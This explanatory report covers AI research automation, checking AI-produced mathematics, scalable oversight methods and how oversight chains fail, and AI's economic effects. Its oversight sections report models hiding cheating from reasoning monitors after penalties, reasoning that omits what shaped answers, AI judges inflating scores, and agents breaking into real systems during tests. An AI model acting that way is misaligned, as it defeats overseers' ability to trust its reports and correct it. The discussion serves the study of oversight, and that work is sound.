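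With a value of 0.7, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 20 months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic because it would reach infinity in a finite time. Nothing real reaches infinity, and they expect some limit to bend the curve into an S long before then, but nobody knows whether it would flatten just above human level or far beyond it.

#### A new way of learning, or no way to judge

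About half the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, extending current trends will give dates that are too early. Kokotajlo replies that current methods might be enough to automate AI research, which would then find the breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI below the level of AGI could help with such a search. This reply depends on AI being good at original research, and the agents that worked on unpublished machine learning papers failed at that.

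Genewein and colleagues describe another possible obstacle, which they call the evaluation problem. An AI that improves itself needs a way to tell whether a change helped. In Go, it can play the new version against the old one. No such test exists for general intelligence, especially above human level, and AI that learned from bad scores could get worse or stop improving. Self-improvement may therefore go furthest in areas like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and make AI's abilities even more uneven.

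### How much AI research has AI taken over?

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts this as Claude leading the work.

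In August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. By Cotra's standard, these figures are consistent with AI research not having reached adequacy, because people were still involved in every part of the work.

The index measures how much AI takes part in research, not how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower because people have to supervise Claude and the share of work in the index may not match the share of time it used to take.

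Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring automation and that using AI to rate AI's work could bias the results. If the company rated both months in the same way, the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come entirely from rater bias. The exact level is less certain, and another company's 26% might mean something different.

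OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But by its own figures, in October its agents completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true if researchers give the agents longer tasks of the kinds they do well, such as monitoring training, and do the rest themselves. An agent that is useful in this way could not yet run a research project.

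Public tests are a poor substitute for companies' internal figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But reproducing someone else's result doesn't require deciding what to study. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing tests concentrate on software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. It mentions one early experiment on research taste, in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts. Choosing between two ideas is part of a researcher's job, but it is easier than coming up with a good one.

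One proposal is to track several measures together, since each has its own weakness. The first is the share of research spending that goes to computers instead of people, which would rise if AI were replacing researchers. It would also rise if experiments became more expensive, so the proposal includes tracking the number of researchers and how they spend their time as well. Randomized trials that compare people with AI would give more direct evidence, but they take much more effort.

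Scientists close to this work are worried enough to have asked governments to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's summary of the paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, the researchers think that within two years AI could mostly automate complex AI projects that take people months.

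The signatories don't claim that an intelligence explosion is certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that they name limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent it. It also notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. These scientists can see internal results that outsiders can't, so their concern is worth taking seriously, though people who build a technology may also overestimate how quickly it will advance. The signatories first ask governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving. A rising share of automated research with little change in the pace of progress would support the slower view, while steadily shorter times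 between equal advances would support the faster one.

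## What people can still check at each stage

People can supervise an AI only if they can tell its good work from its bad work. This gets harder at each stage because fewer people could have done the work themselves, and eventually nobody could. The table shows who can judge work that has no simple test, such as a legal strategy or a research plan.

| Stage | Who can judge the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
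| Single-task parity | Any competent person in the field | A translator reads an AI's translation of a contract |
| Single-task superhuman | A specialist, mostly from the results | A grandmaster studies a chess program's games |
| All-task parity | A specialist with AI help | An engineer uses a second AI to review a large program |
| Individually superhuman | A team or institution | Several laboratories examine an AI's theory of a disease |
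| Group-superhuman | No group of people unaided | A government receives a 50-year plan for its economy |

A lot of work has a simple test, so the situation in the last row is better than it looks. For example, someone who could never design a better battery can still measure how long it lasts.

### What supervisors should stop expecting

What supervisors can expect from an AI depends on where it falls on Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale of ability relative to people, which the chess examples illustrated. If operators can do everything an AI can do, none of its tactics will surprise them. A clearly weaker AI may make a surprising move, but its overall results won't surprise them. When an AI matches their ability, they have to expect to lose some contests with it, and they can no longer rely on safeguards that an AI with about human-level ability could get around.

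A superhuman AI may find strategies that its supervisors would not have thought of, and may do things people had considered impossible. Nobody can predict all its choices. For example, anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as the program does. People can still predict that the program will win. Supervisors therefore have to rely less on approving the AI's methods in advance and more on checking its results. A list of forbidden strategies also becomes less useful, because it includes only those that people have thought of.

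An AI is efficient if human advice can't improve its results. Such an AI finds every opportunity that a person would find, so a supervisor who notices a way to get a high score without doing the work should assume that the AI has found it too. A more capable AI may act faster than people can react and win from positions that look lost, as the chess engine Leela did when it played without one of its knights.

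### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Some of the best AI results in mathematics are also easier to check than to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is an explicit set of formulas that gives the same output for two different inputs, so checking it mostly takes algebra. Others verified it by computer within a day.

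In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page construction that answers a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. An internal version of Claude produced it under his direction. Another mathematician has since formalized the proof, but in November, according to Liu, experts considered it only plausible and were still examining it.

Long arguments are hard to check because a single error can invalidate them, so a reader must go through every step to be sure that one is right. In February, an OpenAI model attempted ten problems from mathematicians' current research, and experts accepted about five of the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

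#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist could easily need more than three hours to check one manuscript, because some run to 170 pages or more.

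About 42% of the main results came with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), a Spanish-language news article from late November. OpenAI had provided Lean proofs for all ten results it published in August.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the most prominent families. As of October 11, it labeled the main result as formalized for 19 of them. The table shows some of the claims.

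| Claimed result | What it is about | Main result formalized? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | How hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain puzzles | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of at most 9/4 | How quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers | Yes |
| Irrationality exponent of π | How closely fractions can approximate π | Yes |
| Mahler conjecture | The volumes of a shape and its mirror-like "dual" | Only for symmetric shapes |
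| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | Whether a program can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| Kakeya sets in four dimensions | How small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction | No |

None of the manuscripts had been peer-reviewed when Xie wrote, and Xie did not run the Lean proofs. A "yes" in the table therefore means that OpenAI supplied a formal proof of the main result, not that someone outside the company had confirmed it.

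Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

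Only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but the true error rate could be higher because specialists have read few of them closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a specialist who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

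In the most systematic check so far, Liu and colleagues ran another AI, their program OSVerify, on 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. This is weak evidence that the other manuscripts' conclusions are right. Even if the 11 were a random sample, nearly a quarter of all the manuscripts could plausibly contain an error that overturns the main conclusion.

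#### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

People can check a Lean proof at any stage, because the software that checks it doesn't need to be as capable as whoever wrote it. In November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. But people don't have to read all of it if they trust the software and can confirm that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly.

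People can still get that second condition wrong. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Critics disputed whether the formal theorem captured OpenAI's claim.

The written paper can also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof was valid even though the written one was wrong.

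Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the written paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is incorrect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who wanted to reuse a step from the paper would still need to check it separately.

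Formal proof also can't show whether a result is important. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, notes that even formal checks will miss exaggerated claims about what a result shows. The models' developers are building a benchmark of how well models find mistakes in mathematics papers, including theorems that are stronger than their proofs justify.

#### Plans and policies

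No software can check a research plan or an economic policy the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Suppose an AI proposes a ten-year program to cure a disease. Experts can check the budget and the references, but not whether the central idea will work, and they may not find out for ten years. Even then, they won't know what another plan would have achieved. If the program fails, it may still have been a good choice given what was known at the start.

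Luck would average out only over a large number of plans. Suppose one AI's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time. A standard calculation shows that testers would need to try nearly 400 plans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could try that many advertising campaigns, but not that many national pension systems.

Until a plan's results are known, people can judge only how good it looks. An AI trained on their approval would learn to write plans that look good, whether or not they are good, and AI is already more persuasive in text than expert humans. Supervision may therefore fail first for work whose quality takes years to show, even if the same AI's proofs and computer programs remain easy to check.

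### When people could check but don't

At all-task parity, specialists could still judge most of the AI's work if they had time to read it, but the AI can produce far more than they can read. Suppose it writes 1,000 reports, 20 of them seriously wrong, and a specialist has time for 50. A random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. Finding one may be enough to show that something is wrong with the system, but the specialist would still miss most of the bad reports. If only one report is dangerously wrong, the specialist has a 5% chance of reading it.

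People also read less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve one AI request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. People lose the skills they no longer practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operators are when it fails.

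Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing AI agents to support the people who supervise them, for instance by making users stop and think at important decisions. Employers could also rotate supervisors before they tire and give them regular practice doing the work themselves. These measures would probably help while people still had the necessary skills, but they slow the work down, so employers have a reason to skip them.

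Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three things that human supervisors might do. They can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so that the two together outperform either alone. The third is the most demanding, and is the kind of synergy that people lost in chess as programs improved. Detecting and correcting errors can remain useful after synergy is gone, if people can recognize a few dangerous errors and intervene only in those cases.

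### Four methods of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot judge unaided. Researchers cannot tell whether a method works without knowing the right answers, so they usually test it on tasks where someone more capable than the supervisor can grade the results.

#### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and it became known as *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result.

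In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages they had no time to read in full, while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. On the exam questions, people scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and beat their own unaided scores by even more. So they must have recognized some of the model's mistakes, even though they were not experts in the subjects.

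Sandwiching is useful up to all-task parity, while human experts can still grade the result. Once an AI is individually superhuman, a team would have to grade it.

#### Weak models supervise strong ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a larger one to stand in for superhuman AI. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the large model's potential survived with:

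Share of the gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak supervisor's score, *S* is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the three scores are 60, 80 and 90, the strong model has recovered two thirds of the gap between *W* and *C*.

GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. This required a training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned a lot about the tasks, so the labels mainly had to show what people wanted.

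This method is meant for the two highest stages, where every human label might come from a judge weaker than the model. Its main limitation is that GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the test tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond all human ability. A strong model may also learn to predict human mistakes accurately, and so give its supervisors the answers they expect.

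#### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it. A judge who couldn't evaluate a long argument might still be able to evaluate the one step the two sides disagreed about.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see whether each quotation was real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

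Part of this improvement came from giving the judge information from the story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider set of tasks. Debate still helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge lacked ability rather than information. The mixed results matter more for supervising superhuman AI, because the judges might have all the evidence and still not understand it.

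#### AI-written critiques

An AI can also point out possible mistakes for a person to check. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

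OSVerify uses a second AI for this last step. One agent proposes errors in a proof, and the other tries to validate them. Liu describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent found no errors in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose which cases to present, so this isn't an independent comparison, but it suggests that a well-organized search for errors can partly make up for a less capable model.

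Critiques are most useful from all-task parity onward, when the AI's work contains errors that specialists could recognize but probably wouldn't find on their own. They can't help if a specialist wouldn't recognize the error even after the critic pointed it out.

### How much weaker can a supervisor be?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each side has an Elo rating for the game, and the gap between the ratings gives the overseer's chance of success, as in chess.

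The two sides also have ratings for general ability, and a one-point gain in general ability doesn't always raise the game rating by one point. Below some level, a player is too bad at the game for slightly more intelligence to help. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off once the player is as good as the game allows. In a game like tic-tac-toe, a person could supervise a far more intelligent AI because both would already play as well as possible.

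Engels and colleagues measured these curves for language models in four games and used them to calculate how often *nested* oversight would succeed if the supervised system had a general rating 400 points higher. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

| Game | Oversight success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
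| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberately planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

Nested oversight would fail almost half the time in debate, the best case, and at least 86% of the time in the other three games. Success rates fall further as the system being supervised gets stronger.

#### What a chain of overseers adds

A chain makes each step easier but adds more steps that can fail. Suppose *n* steps split a gap of *D* points equally, and an overseer has an advantage of *a* points in the game because checking is easier than deceiving the checker. If every step has to succeed, and failures are independent, the Elo formula gives the chance that the whole chain works:

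P = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*

This is a simplified version of the idea with invented ratings, but it shows when a chain is worth having.

| Gap | Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Adding overseers to a chain makes oversight worse unless they have an advantage over the system they are checking. When they do, a larger gap in ability between overseer and system requires more steps. At a gap of 1,200 points, the best chain has six steps but still works only about 19% of the time. A company that wanted to supervise much stronger systems would therefore gain more from finding work that is easy to check than from adding overseers.

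The results also depend on describing oversight ability with a single rating. KataGo's defeats by amateurs show that such ratings can mislead when one side looks for the other's weaknesses. Either the overseer or the system could benefit, because a weak overseer might know one very effective test, and a strong system might find one reliable way past its overseer. The four games are also only rough models of how a company would supervise a real system.

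### Can a group supervise an AI that beats every individual?

An AI that outperforms any one person can still lose to a well-run group, so a group might also be able to check its work. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a certain error. If their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will notice it. But if each also has a 5% chance of objecting to something correct, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The group therefore needs a way to decide which objections are right. And if none of the ten is able to notice the error, adding more people with the same abilities won't help.

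Mathematicians have already started to organize groups of specialists to check proofs. On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the disproof. At their request, OpenAI immediately published both the written proof and a Lean version so that others could look for errors.

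Hindustan Times reports, however, that OpenAI withheld a physics result from the same day. The result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. They could save time by dividing the pages, but then nobody would read the whole argument, and they could easily miss an error in how the parts fit together. Keeping the proof private also prevents other people from looking for errors.

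An institution can divide the checking among people who have different information and authority. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight in a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer looks for patterns of errors over many patients, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to retrain the system. The developer might notice that the AI does slightly worse on one brand of scanner, which no single report would reveal.

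Group review doesn't carry over to a group-superhuman AI, because checking work is itself a cognitive task. The group would miss errors that the AI could find, and would be worse than the AI at organizing the review, choosing which parts to test and settling disagreements between reviewers. A larger committee wouldn't fix this, because the AI also outperforms larger committees.

Checks that don't depend on understanding the AI's reasoning would still work. A computer can verify a Lean proof, and a clinical trial can measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure. But the trial can't detect harm that appears after it ends, and someone has to decide what to measure. If people used only results that pass such tests, they would have to give up much of the AI's advice on policy, strategy and research direction, for which no such test exists.

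### Relying on AI supervisors

If people can't check the work of an AI that outperforms groups of people, another AI might check it for them. AI critics already find errors that people miss, and they don't get tired. They could also read all of the work instead of only a sample. People would then supervise the AI critic, or the first in a chain of AIs that each supervise the next.

The supervisor has to make different mistakes from the system it checks. If a model makes a serious error in 10% of its reports and an independent checker misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of the reports contain an undetected error. If the checker is a copy that shares most of the model's blind spots and misses four fifths, 8% do. The model that wrote OpenAI's 11 manuscripts had overlooked the mistakes that OSVerify later found in all of them. AI judges of freelance projects gave other AIs scores two or three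 times too high. A company that uses AI supervisors should therefore regularly give them work that people know is flawed and record how many of the flaws they catch.

#### AI as an alignment researcher

Some researchers also want AI to help develop methods of supervision. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that studies how to make AI do what people intend. If thousands of copies worked on the problem, research on supervision might keep pace with research that makes AI more capable.

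Research by AI agents is most promising on problems with a clear score. In weak-to-strong training, for example, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and a computer can calculate how much of the performance gap between them is recovered. AI agents could therefore try thousands of training methods and keep the best. But the methods they find might raise the score on known tasks and still fail on tasks beyond human ability, where nobody can calculate the score.

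Much of alignment research has no score. Someone has to decide which experiments would reveal a dangerous system and whether a good result is reassuring. The evidence so far on whether agents can do this is discouraging. METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and researchers rejected the agents' results on two unpublished machine learning papers. Agents may have improved since, but doing well on scored problems would not show that they had improved at unscored ones.

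Relying on AI for this research is also circular, because people would need to trust the AI's conclusion that a supervision method works before they could reliably supervise that AI. They could reduce the problem by starting with weaker models they understand well, and by having different models and outside researchers repeat each important experiment. These steps would help only if people understood the experiments well enough to tell when a test was unfair.

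#### Can supervisors read the AI's reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This gives human or AI supervisors a chance to see how a model reached its conclusion. For instance, a research plan might look excellent, but the reasoning might show that the model never checked an important assumption.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

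Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on its tasks. The model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Later that year, researchers from several AI companies and universities warned that readable reasoning was useful but that developers might lose it by rewarding brevity, training models to make their reasoning look good, or building models that think in lists of numbers instead of words.

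Even readable reasoning may be too long for people to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents' reasoning as dense, long and produced faster than users can follow, so supervisors will probably depend on summaries. For its October manuscripts, OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. If an AI also writes the summary, people are again relying on one AI to report another's reasoning.

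## What each stage would change in work, security and power

AI already matches skilled people at many single tasks, so its effects on work should be measurable by now. Studies have found clear gains on particular tasks, much smaller gains for whole companies, and conflicting evidence about its effect on jobs.

### Output so far

In a study published in 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The newest agents gained the most, while the most experienced ones became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

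The evidence on programming is mixed. In 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and let them use AI on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026, METR reported a second experiment, in which programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The margin of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest gains.

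Company-wide effects are harder to find. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in February 2026. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

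These results can all be right. If AI halves the time for tasks that fill a fifth of the working day, it saves 10% of the day. The company produces more only if its staff use the saved time well and the next person in the process can keep up. A legal department that drafts contracts twice as fast gains little if one partner still has to approve them all.

### Jobs so far

Higher output per worker can reduce employment or increase it, depending on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI lets each translator do 25% more work. If lower prices raise demand for translation by 10%, the industry needs 12% fewer translators. If demand rises by 40%, it needs 12% more.

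The best-known evidence of job losses comes from a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The economists compared workers within the same firms, which rules out the explanation that exposed firms were doing badly. Other causes that affect junior staff most are harder to rule out, such as companies correcting for too much hiring during the pandemic.

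Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than about 2%. Their data end before AI agents became useful, and an average over all workers could hide losses among the youngest.

A 2026 study by Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. This fits both earlier studies, because a firm that stops hiring juniors can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. The evidence suggests that single-task parity has made some occupations harder to enter but has not yet caused large job losses overall.

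### How one superhuman skill can matter

An AI that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous even if it can't draw a floor plan. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari reports OpenAI's view that a model can have serious consequences without outperforming people at every task. Cybersecurity is the clearest example because an attacker can try many targets and needs only a few successes. If an AI has a 1% chance of breaking into any one company, copies of it can try 500 companies at once, with about a 99% chance of breaking into at least one.

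The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models completed about 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack to gain control of a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. The test also didn't compare the model with the best human attackers.

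OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Given suitable tools and access, a model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, but in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

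This definition doesn't compare models with people. Teams of expert hackers can also find such flaws, so a model could be Critical without being single-task superhuman. Such a model could still be more dangerous than the best hacker in the world, because many copies of it could run at once without rest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and during development for a model rated Critical, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards when it adopted this version of the framework in 2025, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

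OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the stronger safeguards partly to that breach. It was one of several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real systems during tests.

The same skill helps defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to test the fix and get thousands of organizations to install it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a US order from June that directs federal agencies to strengthen their systems against attacks that use AI. If defenders get good models first and install fixes quickly, superhuman hacking could eventually make software safer. The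 years before that are more worrying, especially for hospitals and small towns with old computers and nobody to update them.

### Labor that a company can build

All-task parity would have a much larger economic effect, because companies could then build workers as they now build machines. A standard formula in economics shows why this matters:

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (such as machines and buildings) and *L* is labor. The table shows what happens when investors add capital, with everything starting at 1.

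| Capital | Output if labor stays the same | Output if labor grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

With a fixed number of workers, eight times as much capital only doubles output, because there is nobody to run most of the new machines. Investors can't increase the number of workers today, but at all-task parity, labor (*L*) would include AI copies as well as people, so investors could increase both capital and labor. If machines and AI workers together returned 30% per year and their owners reinvested all of it, the economy would double about every 2.6 years.

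Wages would depend on the price of AI that can do the same work. An employer won't pay someone $40 an hour for work that an AI does equally well for $3. People might still earn more in jobs where others want a human, such as nanny or priest. Wages could also stay high for a while if chips were so scarce that an hour of AI work was expensive too.

In this formula, labor receives two thirds of all income. If AI copies did 90% of the labor, people's share would fall from 67% to about 7%, and the rest would go to the owners of machines and AI. People's total wages would stay the same only if the economy grew tenfold. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments would need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. They also expect explosive growth to do great environmental damage, because efficiency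 gains usually lead people to produce and consume more.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from a few percent over ten years to an explosion. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of this range to whether forecasters expect AGI. AI researchers usually do and economists usually don't, so the low forecasts cover only what recent models can do and are little help in judging what would happen at all-task parity.

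#### Bottlenecks

The formula treats all labor as interchangeable, but AI at all-task parity could do only cognitive work. Suppose an economy needs cognitive work (*C*) and physical work (*P*) in equal amounts, and AI multiplies cognitive work by 100. The result depends on how well one can replace the other.

| Can cognitive work replace physical work? | Formula for output | Output (starts at 1) |
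|---|---|---|
| Completely | (*C* + *P*) / 2 | 50.5 |
| Partly | √(*C* × *P*) | 10 |
| Hardly at all | 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*P*) | 1.98 |

A construction company with unlimited free architects still needs bricklayers, though better plans can save some of their time. In the bottom row, bricklayers would become the scarce input, and their wages would probably rise.

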